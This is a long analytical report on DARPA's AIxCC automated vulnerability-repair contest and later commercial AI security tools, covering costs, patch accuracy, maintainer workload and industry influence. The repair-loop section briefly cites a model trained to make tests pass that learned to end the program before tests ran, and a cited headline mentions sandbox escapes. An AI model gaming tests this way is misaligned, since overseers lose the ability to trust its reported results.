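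Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, which pointed the system to the suspect lines. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a tool to check proposed changes, but there is much less evidence that the systems could find a subtle flaw somewhere in a large codebase.

The finalists also missed flaws that they should have found. Plain fuzzing could find 34 flaws, but only 32 of the 54 that the finalists found were among these; the other 22 were beyond it. All seven systems must therefore have missed two that fuzzing could find. Individual teams missed many more, usually for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that checked a proof only once discarded it. One of PDFBox's harnesses led to six flaws, and the shallowest stopped the program before a fuzzer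 could reach the deeper ones. Either problem could occur with real software.

For repairs, Zhang and colleagues tested two fairly simple agents: one of the eight that Team Atlanta had combined in Atlantis, and Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. They repaired 31 and 33 of the 63 flaws respectively, covering 36 different flaws between them. The finalists repaired 43, including 16 that neither agent repaired, but missed nine that at least one agent did.

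The finalists' advantage was real but not enormous for two years' work by seven teams. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents worked under laboratory conditions, while a finalist's system had to find and prove most flaws before repairing them, and had dozens of other jobs to handle. Atlantis, for example, allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and on one Wireshark task the build took most of that time. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues credited the agents only with patches that passed a manual review, which may have been stricter than the contest's checks.

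The agents did best on textbook repairs, such as adding a missing length check like the one in the photo program. With the 16 flaws that only the finalists repaired, the crash report more often pointed to the wrong place, or the obvious fix would have changed what the program did.

### Staying up for six days

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits' 219.4. Much of that lead came from the later batches. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but Trail of Bits added little after the third batch and Theori added little after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark filled both teams' disks. Wireshark's 47 harnesses compile to about 21 gigabytes, and a system that kept several copies could need a terabyte.

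Other teams had different technical failures. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory and never recovered, and from then on the system produced only proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for proofs, more than any team except Team Atlanta, but because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches, it earned only 14 points for repairs and finished sixth overall. Even Atlantis failed silently on every task from POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

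It's reasonable for a contest to reward a system for staying up, because a repair tool that fills the disk on a large project is bad even if its patches are clever. Research prototypes fail this way so often that a contest that ignored such failures would make them look better than they are. Wireshark was also a fair test, because real projects are that large. The contest gave security researchers a rare public demonstration that disk management can matter more than a better method of analysis.

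Ordinary users can intervene when a tool fails, which teams could not do for six days in the final. Someone who ran RoboDuck, Theori's system, on Wireshark would notice that the disk was full, delete some files and start again, losing perhaps an evening. In the final, a failure on Wireshark also lost a team points on unrelated projects in later batches. The reliability that won the contest was also specific to the contest's cloud, and Atlantis could not run elsewhere until its makers reworked it.

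Rewarding reliability made the contest more like operating a large computing service than maintaining a program, and made the ranking less informative about whose methods were better. A maintainer choosing between Buttercup and RoboDuck learns almost nothing from the nine points that separated them. The organisers could have assessed both reliability and the quality of the methods by restarting every system at the beginning of each batch and publishing the results with and without the failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers could also enter simple systems of their own for comparison.

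### What a $152 task cost

Tasks cost about $152 each on average. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kathleen Fisher compared the cost per task with the cost of a person's time and called it "super, super cheap".

A "task success" in Carney's slides is a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle. One repaired flaw could therefore count as three or four successes, and a system could succeed without repairing anything. Carney also reports in the slides that the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, but he does not give the number of successes there.

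At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the final offered at most 1,939. To reach that maximum, all seven teams would have had to prove, patch and bundle every one of the 63 planted flaws and the 25 real ones in Zhang and colleagues' list, and judge all 13 alerts correctly. DARPA may have counted repeated proofs of the same flaw, in which case Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs could make up half of the total. Or the $152 may cover only the language models, since $82,000 would pay for about 540 successes at that price.

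The second explanation fits the scores better. Each scored proof was worth between 1 and 2 points and each patch between 3 and 6, so the teams' points limit how many successes they could have had. With verdicts and bundles included, the total number of successes must be between about 400 and 710.

| Spending counted | Divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All seven teams, $359,000 | About 2,360 successes, with repeats | $152 |
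| Language models only, $82,000 | About 540 successes | $152 |
| All seven teams, $359,000 | 400 to 710 successes that earned points | $500 to $900 |
| All seven teams, $359,000 | 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired | $8,350 |
| Trail of Bits only, $39,600 | The 19 flaws it repaired | $2,080 |

The $8,350 is the cost per repaired planted flaw when seven systems all do the same work. A user would run only one, so the figure overstates what a user would pay. It also leaves out the real flaws that the systems patched, and including them would lower it to about $6,500. Trail of Bits' $2,080 is probably the most useful figure in the table because it covers everything one good system spent, including on failures. Theori won an award for spending the least per repaired flaw.

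Around $2,000 for a repair could still be a bargain, since a few days of a security consultant's time can easily cost more. But it is about 14 times the figure that DARPA publicised, and it leaves out two years of development, the harnesses that came with each project and the time someone spends reading the patch. The comparison with bounties is also loose. Companies pay bounties only for real flaws that they did not know about, and they pay nothing for unsuccessful searches, whereas most of the successes in the final concerned flaws that the organisers had written themselves.

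More than three-quarters of the teams' spending went on ordinary computing rather than language models, so cheaper models alone would not have saved them much. A project that already has fuzzing machines might pay much less than these figures suggest.

### The real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which are the closest thing in the final to actual maintenance. There are three published counts:

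- 18, in Carney's slides from the award ceremony in August 2025. Six were in C and 12 in Java, and the systems had patched 11, all in Java.
- 25, in Zhang and colleagues' study. They were spread over ten projects, and the systems had patched 12.
- 27, in Woeste's account of how the flaws were reported. These are the candidates that engineers at Ada Logics, a security company, managed to reproduce.

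None of the three sources explains the differences. The 18 was probably provisional, since the organisers were still checking and reporting flaws at the time. The gap between 25 and 27 could come from different judgements about which crashes have the same cause, as Woeste counts candidate issues and Zhang and colleagues count distinct vulnerabilities. The counts may also differ because the organisers had built a handful of tasks around real flaws, which one person could count as planted and another as real.

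Of the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, 13 were in PDFBox and POI. Most of those 13 let a specially made file crash the program by using up its memory or a part of it called the stack. This can matter on a server that handles other people's files, but it does not let anybody take over the machine. A few of the flaws in C code were of more dangerous kinds, including memory overflows in curl and Wireshark. The organisers scored real flaws in the same way as planted ones, by whether the program crashed, so teams had no reason to look for the dangerous ones first.

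Ada Logics needed several rounds of testing, with help from the teams and the organisers, before it reported anything. Some of the flaws had disappeared by then because the projects had changed their code. ARPA-H reports that the maintainers of one project had found and fixed their flaw in parallel, and Carney's slides suggest that the project was systemd. OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw, but the project hadn't fixed it.

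Other flaws were outside the project's threat model, its statement of what it treats as a security problem. POI's maintainers tell users in theirs to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they did not treat an error caused by a bad file as a flaw, although it counted as one in the contest. They might also have dismissed some of the seven flaws the organisers planted in POI, such as one that requests far too much memory.

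Woeste does not say how many of the 27 led to a fix. She names six affected projects, which had only ten of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list. The six do not include PDFBox or POI, so she may have named only the projects where something still needed fixing.

Weak reports like these take up a lot of maintainers' time. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from the foundation that looks after much of the open-source software used in cloud computing, describes maintainers receiving many AI-generated reports of things that are not vulnerabilities under the project's threat model, such as a program being able to perform privileged actions when only an administrator can run it. Each report can take hours or even days to evaluate. After the AIxCC final, Ada Logics did much of that work before the maintainers heard about the flaws, and DARPA's $152 figure does not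 include the time Ada Logics spent.

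## Whether automatic patches are correct and accepted

Current AI agents can stop most known crashes, but often without fixing the underlying flaw. In two studies from September and October 2026, between a third and a half of the patches that stopped a crash failed stricter tests. Maintainers reject nearly half of the fixes that coding agents propose. curl's lead maintainer says writing the fix is usually the quick part of the job.

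### The repair loop

To repair a flaw, an AIxCC system worked out the cause of the crash, drafted a patch, rebuilt the program, reran the input that had triggered the crash, and ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, it tried again. Four finalists built a separate component to find the cause of the crash. One finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped the project's tests.

A patch that gets through the loop compiles, stops one known crash and leaves the tested features working. No step checks whether the program does what its developers intended. The developers usually wrote the project's tests before anyone knew about the flaw, so few tests cover inputs close to those that trigger it. A model can also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted patching, cites a model that was trained to make all the tests pass and learned to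 end the program before they ran.

### A wrong patch that passes every check

Suppose the photo program from the first section also reads a newer file format, which stores the caption's length in two bytes instead of one. The bytes 0 and 5 mean a length of 5. The program reads them in the wrong order and gets 5 × 256, or 1,280:

```
n = read_two_bytes(file);   /* wrong order: 5 becomes 1,280 */
copy(caption, file, n);     /* caption has room for 64 bytes */
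```

A photo with the caption "Paris" therefore crashes the program. The crash report points to the second line, and an agent inserts the same check that was right in the first section:

```
if (n > 64) return ERROR;
```

The patched program compiles, the Paris photo no longer crashes it, and the project's tests pass because all their sample photos are in the old format. But the program now refuses to open the Paris photo, which is a valid file. It does open a photo with a 256-letter caption, but the file records that length as 1 and 0, which the program reads as 1, so it shows only the first letter. A correct patch would read the bytes in the right order and keep the length check.

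Testing with more photos that crash the program would not expose the bad patch, because the patch stops all of these crashes. To notice the mistake, somebody has to open an ordinary photo and know what its caption should be.

Shen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should bundle a function's arguments into a list once there are 15 of them, but a wrong number in the code made it miss one situation. When the program ran, mruby treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened. With the agent's patch, similar operations could still crash, and if the first argument happened to be a list, mruby continued with the wrong arguments and gave no error.

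### What a manual review found in 2025

Zhang and colleagues manually checked patches from the two simple agents they had compared with the AIxCC finalists. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Each agent ran three times on each of the 63 planted flaws, starting with a working proof and a crash report. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that had passed the build, the proof and the project's tests.

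Of 53 results from Claude Code that passed every automatic check, 20 (38%) were wrong. For the agent from Atlantis, 26 of 57 (46%) were wrong. These totals seem to count flaws rather than individual patches, because subtracting the wrong results leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of flaws the agents repaired according to the study. A flaw counted as repaired if any of an agent's three runs produced a correct patch, so a single run should be expected to repair fewer.

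The two agents' language model fees came to $341, while reviewing the 110 results took two person-weeks. The review took roughly 45 minutes per result, even though the reviewers already knew what the organisers had planted.

The reviewers found several kinds of error:

- Some patches treated the wrong cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, the agents often capped the number of repetitions and left the faulty exit condition alone.
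- Some repairs were incomplete. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agents changed the files that the crash reports named but missed a combined copy of the same code.
- Some patches changed what the program did. One for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at edges. Another, for an archive tool, rewrote the links inside an archive when it only needed to check that they were safe.
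- A few introduced new flaws. One patch for systemd deleted a line that released memory, so the program leaked it.
- Others showed a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, the agents confused the length that a network packet claims for itself, which an attacker can falsify, with the length that the program had verified.

#### The finalists' accuracy

The finalists' own patch accuracy in the contest ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The third column below follows from the other two.

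| Team | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the manual review. The organisers counted a patch as inaccurate if it did not stop the crash or if other patches already covered the flaw. They left out patches that broke a test. A wrong patch that passed the automatic checks could count as accurate. The contest figure can therefore understate or overstate the share of correct patches.

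Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading much into the highest and lowest scores. Most of Theori's and FuzzingBrain's bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because several parts of each system were working on the same flaw without checking for duplicates. Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect score to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch, and do not conclude that it had solved the problem.

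The real flaws that the systems found in the final provide a smaller test of their patches. All 11 patches in DARPA's first count were for flaws in Java, and none was for the six flaws found in C. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, three of the 11 patches had no accompanying proof of the flaw, so nobody could rerun a crash to test them. The systems had repaired many planted flaws in C, so the language alone does not explain the difference. Six flaws are also too few to conclude much from.

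### What helped

The more accurate systems tended to add at least one of three checks to the basic loop. The simplest was to test a patch against several inputs that trigger the same flaw, which catches a patch that blocks only one of them. Trail of Bits used up to 15 inputs and Shellphish up to 20.

Shellphish also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for crashes the patch had missed. Team Atlanta, Shellphish and FuzzingBrain had a language model review at least some of their patches. Shellphish's reviewer checked whether a patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects.

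The evidence that these checks caused the better results is weak, because the seven systems differed in many other ways. Theori tested its patches against every proof it had and still scored 31.7%. Extra proofs and extra fuzzing only detect crashes, so neither would catch the bad patch for the Paris photo. A reviewing model might catch it, unless it made the same mistake about the file format as the model that wrote the patch.

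### Newer models, stricter tests

The 2025 figures come from older models. Shen and colleagues' *PatchBench*, from September 2026, tested 11 newer set-ups, including the top three AIxCC systems, on 213 tasks in C and C++. The researchers picked flaws whose proper repair lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Because models may remember published fixes, they also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the nearby code. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own.

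Patches from the best three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the tasks. When Shen and colleagues tested the patches on more crashing inputs, the success rate fell to between 75% and 82%. It fell to about half when the patched program also had to behave properly on ordinary inputs. Testing only the original crash would therefore have missed many bad patches. All the agents failed on 67 of the tasks, and larger budgets did not help.

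These tasks are harder than average, so results should be better on typical flaws. But the habit they expose seems common. On the earlier benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model changed a function named in the crash report in 81% of its patches. When the developers had made their repair somewhere else, it still did so 64% of the time.

For the test on ordinary inputs, Shen and colleagues compared each program with a version they had repaired and checked by hand. A maintainer fixing a new flaw has no such version, so this test is much easier to use in research than in maintenance.

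In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) checked an agent's finished patches with tests written by the projects' developers. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, choosing cases in which the developers had added a new test along with their fix. The agent never saw that test.

One of their examples is a bug in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. PHP crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. A patch could reject every mixture of types, which would stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as the number 9.9 with the text "0". The developers' new test checks one of these mixtures, and that patch fails it.

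| Model | Stops the proof | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, wrote patches that stopped the proof for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' test. The projects' older tests would have caught at most six of the 33. Opus 4.7 still did clearly better than Sonnet 4.0, passing the developers' test on 68 bugs compared with 49. Some of the failures may be unfair, because a patch can solve the problem in a reasonable way that the developers didn't choose.

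Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a proof, in the form of readable source code, for the bugs in Go. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' test rose only from 42% to 48%. The proof mostly helped the model stop that particular crash.

#### A better result in Python

The most favourable evidence comes from *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested several AI tools on 100 real flaws in Python software. The tools produced 119 patches that stopped the attack, and 104 of them also passed the project's tests. On manual review, 98 of the 104 were correct, so only 6% of the patches that passed both checks were wrong. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so the result is not due to newer models.

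To check that a patch stopped the attack, Bui and colleagues used the test that the developers had written for their own fix. The agents could run this test while they worked, and they knew which lines the developers had changed. Even so, the best agent repaired only 41 of the 100 flaws. Good tests made the failures easy to spot, but for a newly discovered flaw, somebody has to write those tests first.

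The type of flaw matters too, although findings differ on which types are hard to patch. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws and found that just over half took a fundamentally wrong approach. Patches for endless loops succeeded most often, at 45%, while none of the patches for poor input checking succeeded. In the AIxCC study, however, endless loops made up four of the seven Java flaws for which neither the finalists nor the two simple agents produced a valid patch. A maintainer would therefore struggle to decide in advance which flaws to leave to a machine.

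### The people who receive the reports

Maintainers were already short of time when AI-written reports began to arrive. The curl project paid for vulnerability reports from April 2019 to the end of January 2026. In that time it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in the early years to less than 5% from 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, blamed AI and ended the payments to remove the incentive to invent flaws. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he showed one report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

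Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, complained instead that Google had sent them reports of real bugs without patches. They called these reports "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Even when a report is accurate, a volunteer still has to write the fix if no patch comes with it.

One remedy is for someone else to check the findings first, as Ada Logics did after the AIxCC final. In several cases, the projects then received a system's patch along with the report. Woeste says the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranged that work, and OpenSSF plan to keep checking both reports and proposed patches. This spares the maintainers the work, but someone has to pay the people who do it instead.

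Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports to curl have practically disappeared since the spring and that most reports are now accurate, with good proofs. Every report curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent, and about ten reports arrived each day during one week in October. Other projects may be worse off. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that a Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

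### Whether a tested patch lightens the load

Chin and colleagues argue that curl and FFmpeg had trouble because the automated systems only found flaws. A system that also proves the flaw is real and supplies a tested patch would do much of the work that was left to the maintainers.

curl had a chance to try something close to this in November 2026, after joining OSS-Scanner, a free service from Anthropic. The service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one go, with proofs and, in many cases, patches. Stenberg gives the project's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

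| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Still, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing. Some of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

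In his talk he estimated that each issue takes hours to days to assess, and said, "Once confirmed, the fix itself is usually quick". If that is typical, a patch saves maintainers the shorter part of the work. It may save more in a project like FFmpeg, whose maintainers asked for patches.

A proof should help with the assessment if it is sound. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated files and instructions for reproducing a bug, compared with 5.1% of the others. Reports written with AI were more complete than the rest but not necessarily more valid.

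#### How often maintainers merge AI patches

Merge rates, the share of proposed changes that a project accepts, are the broadest evidence on whether maintainers want these patches. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) identified 1,293 security-related changes proposed by coding agents on GitHub. Projects merged 68% of those in Python and 51% of those in Rust, the language with the lowest rate. For fixes in general, *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which projects rejected 46% of the agents' proposals.

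Popular projects also accept coding agents' changes less often than human ones, according to research reviewed in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). One comparison found that projects accepted changes made with Claude Code less often than changes the same people had written themselves for the same projects. But a rejection does not always mean that the patch was bad. Many were not accepted because the reviewer lost interest or somebody had already proposed the same change.

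A high merge rate may reflect trust or habit as much as correct code, so acceptance doesn't prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' fixes for slow software, which are easier to judge than security repairs. Projects that had never dealt with a particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had already merged 20 or more of its changes accepted 70%. In the projects that merged nearly everything, 97% of the accepted fixes from Codex had no third-party review.

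Merge rates do not settle Chin and colleagues' argument, because they do not measure how long maintainers spent on each patch. Most of these changes also came from general coding agents, probably without proof of a flaw. FuzzingBrain, which checks each finding before reporting it, has a better record. Projects have fixed most of the confirmed flaws it reported, using its patches or their own. These results suggest that careful checking by the sender helps at least as much as the patch does.

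Projects can also reduce the work of rejecting bad patches. At curl, nobody needs to look at a proposed change until it has passed about 200 automatic checks. These catch broken code, but a patch like the one for the Paris photo would pass unless a check covered the right case. By October 2026, curl was receiving many more changes written with AI, some from people who did not seem to understand what they were submitting. The project responded by limiting every contributor to two open proposals at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of 221 prominent projects. Of these, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

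## Whether commercial AI would have produced the same tools anyway

AI companies would very probably have built tools to find and repair software flaws without AIxCC, and by late 2026 their tools had found far more flaws than the finalists' systems. The contest's clearest effect on these companies was that members of the winning team moved to Microsoft and built a scanner that Windows developers now use. It is much harder to say how long Microsoft and the other companies would have taken without the prize.

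The contest depended on commercial AI from the start. The finalists built their systems on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Team Atlanta ran more than 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, through a single OpenAI model, according to *From research to reality*, Microsoft's interview with team leader Taesoo Kim.

### What the AI companies have found and fixed

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 partners search important software with Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the newer model probably explains much of a rise that large.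 Bruce Schneier, a security writer, disputes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better at this than other companies' models. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12% of the reports. Projects had fixed 58% of the far smaller number of flaws that FuzzingBrain found. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and several maintainers have asked it to slow down.

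VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had not yet told most maintainers about those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. But neither company explains the large difference between 217 and 629.

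Repairs go faster when a company is fixing its own code. Anthropic's Claude Security, a scanning tool that also proposes fixes, helped business customers patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak, which gives approved defenders its models and security tools. One of these tools, Codex Security, scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software classified over 500,000 as fixed. The larger number may include flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code for some other reason.

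In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run of an automated system that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and generated patches for them. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more control of a machine than they should have. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI cited. But OpenAI says maintainers "are moving quickly" to patch, which suggests that some Linux flaws were still open.

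Google started earlier than either. Its Project Zero team published Naptime, a framework for finding vulnerabilities with language models, in June 2024, two months before the AIxCC semifinal. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, which Google tried on SQLite after Team Atlanta found a flaw there. So the contest seems to have influenced Google's choice of target, but it did not give Google the idea of using language models to find vulnerabilities. Google announced its repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, saying that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months. That work therefore began before the AIxCC final.

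| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | DARPA announces AIxCC |
| June 2024 | Google publishes Naptime |
| August 2024 | AIxCC semifinal |
| Summer 2025 | AIxCC final and awards |
| October 2025 | Google announces CodeMender |
| March 2026 | OpenAI opens Codex Security as a preview |
| April 2026 | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing |
| May 2026 | Microsoft announces its scanner, MDASH |

The AIxCC final publicly demonstrated automatic repair a few months before most of these products appeared. But companies need time to build a product, so the gap between the announcements exaggerates the contest's lead. Google's dates are the best evidence that a company would have built its tools without the contest, but even Naptime came out ten months after DARPA announced the contest, and Google was a contest partner.

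### The winning team at Microsoft

Two of the ten researchers behind OSS-CRS, Kim and HyungSeok Han, list Microsoft as an affiliation. Kim is now a vice president there, on leave from Georgia Tech, according to Microsoft's *Taesoo Kim posts*. He says he and several teammates won AIxCC, then chose a company and joined it together.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a scanner its new team built. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised AI agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue over whether each finding is real, and others try to write an input that triggers the flaw. If Microsoft ran it on the photo program, one agent might flag the unchecked caption length. Another, playing the developer, might object that no valid photo has a caption that long, and a third could settle the argument by producing a picture that crashes the program.

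Kim says that developers often dismiss a report because they have documented the behaviour, so the agents now test each finding against that objection before a person sees it. Such dismissals were one of the problems with the real flaws from the AIxCC final.

Microsoft says the MDASH scanner helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, and it had released patches for all 16 by 12 May 2026. In Microsoft's own tests on old versions of two Windows components, the scanner found 27 of 28 past flaws in one and all seven in the other. The tests covered a small number of cases, and Microsoft warns that the results do not predict how many future flaws the scanner will catch.

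Kim says any full-time Microsoft employee can run MDASH on a laptop, and that Windows developers have started including it in their routine checks before a release. This is level 4 for finding flaws, and so far the best example of outsiders routinely using a tool that descends from AIxCC. A search for Atlantis's code in other products would probably miss this example, because Microsoft says it took lessons from the contest. Windows updates have also very probably delivered the 16 repairs to many computers, which is level 5, but Microsoft credits MDASH only with helping to find those flaws.

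Repair has again developed more slowly than detection. Kim says MDASH proposes fixes, but the five stages Microsoft lists end with proving that a flaw exists, and he says his team is still working towards fully automatic repair. The team hopes to have the system write a working attack for each flaw, then check that the patch stops it.

Kim says that AIxCC influenced "every single activity" of his team at Microsoft, but he won the contest and so is not a neutral judge of it. He had also worked on the subject for his whole career, so Microsoft might have hired him anyway. However, the contest made a large group work on one complete system for two years, and the group then went from a design to a production system in about six months. Kim gives much of the credit for that speed to Microsoft's money and engineers, though the two years of practice very likely helped too.

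#### The system or the model

Microsoft argues that the system around the models matters more than any one model. If so, contest experience should stay valuable as models improve. The view that commercial AI overtook the prize implies that this experience will lose its value.

The best available numbers come from CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. A tool gets the source code and a rough description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. In May 2026, MDASH scored 88.45% using models that anyone could buy, while the next entry scored 83.1%. Six weeks later, OpenAI reported 85.6% for a single specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which closed almost half of that gap. MDASH later reached 96.55%, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft MDASH Gains Defender Integration at Build 2026*. A fairer test would run the same models with and without MDASH.

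Kim says that a general-purpose agent inside MDASH catches more than half of all the bugs, though mostly the shallow ones. So a company with a good model and no contest winners could probably get about half of MDASH's findings, but would miss more of the difficult flaws. This fits the contest reasonably well, since simple tools produced many of the results there too.

The original AIxCC systems have aged, but some of the same people have since built a newer one that leads at finding flaws.

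#### Trail of Bits and OpenAI

Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up, worked with a commercial laboratory by contract instead. OpenAI built Patch the Planet with the company, which committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up fuzzing for dozens of entry points in under a day, which they estimate would take at least several weeks by hand. That setup includes writing harnesses, which AIxCC's organisers had done for the contestants, so the engineers were using a commercial model for part of the problem that the contest had left out.

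They also built a system that searches for mistakes similar to old vulnerabilities elsewhere. Microsoft gives MDASH's agents much the same task. But Trail of Bits was an established security company long before AIxCC, and OpenAI could have hired it for its reputation alone. The partnership is therefore weaker evidence of the contest's influence than Kim's move is.

### What the contest made public

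The companies keep their strongest security models for approved customers. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of organisations in Daybreak's more restricted tier, whereas anyone may download the seven AIxCC systems. This helps volunteers whom OpenAI has not approved, but the advantage is limited because the open systems still need a language model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its ordinary models can block legitimate defensive work. A maintainer running an AIxCC system might therefore still need a company's permission, or a model that runs on their own machine.

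The software flaws used in the contest are also public, but the companies have preferred other tests. Microsoft and OpenAI both promoted their 2026 tools with scores on CyberGym. Like AIxCC, CyberGym draws on OSS-Fuzz projects, but it has about 24 times as many flaws.

The checking that Ada Logics did after the final has closer parallels in industry. Anthropic now pays six outside firms to reproduce many of its findings before maintainers hear about them, and Trail of Bits checks every finding from Patch the Planet. But security companies checked reports by hand long before AIxCC, so the resemblance does not show that anyone copied the contest. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the foundation that advised AIxCC, to help maintainers deal with the reports, and it could have learned from the contest's experience that way.

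### Whether the finalists' tools cost less

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists' tools are "far cheaper" than products from OpenAI and Anthropic and similarly effective. It quotes Trent Brunson's warning about the cost of Claude but gives no price for running the finalists' tools. Brunson's employer, Trail of Bits, sells security work and Theori sells Xint, so both stand to gain from the comparison.

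The comparison is also confused because the contest systems buy their tokens from the same companies. When Chin and colleagues ran Atlantis on eight projects, it used a mix of Claude and GPT-4o. The comparison should therefore be about which tool achieves more with the same number of tokens. A contest system could well do better. It leaves part of the search to fuzzers, which need no tokens, and Kim says that conventional analysis tools are much faster and cheaper than a language model for jobs such as tracing which parts of a program call which others.

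Published costs vary widely:

| Work | Cost counted | Result | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis on eight projects, 2026 | Language models, at most $400 | 10 flaws found | $40 |
| OpenAI's Linux run, 2026 | Language models, $1.2 million | 948 flaws confirmed, with patches | $1,270 |
| Trail of Bits in the AIxCC final, 2025 | Language models and computing, $39,600 | 19 flaws repaired | $2,080 |

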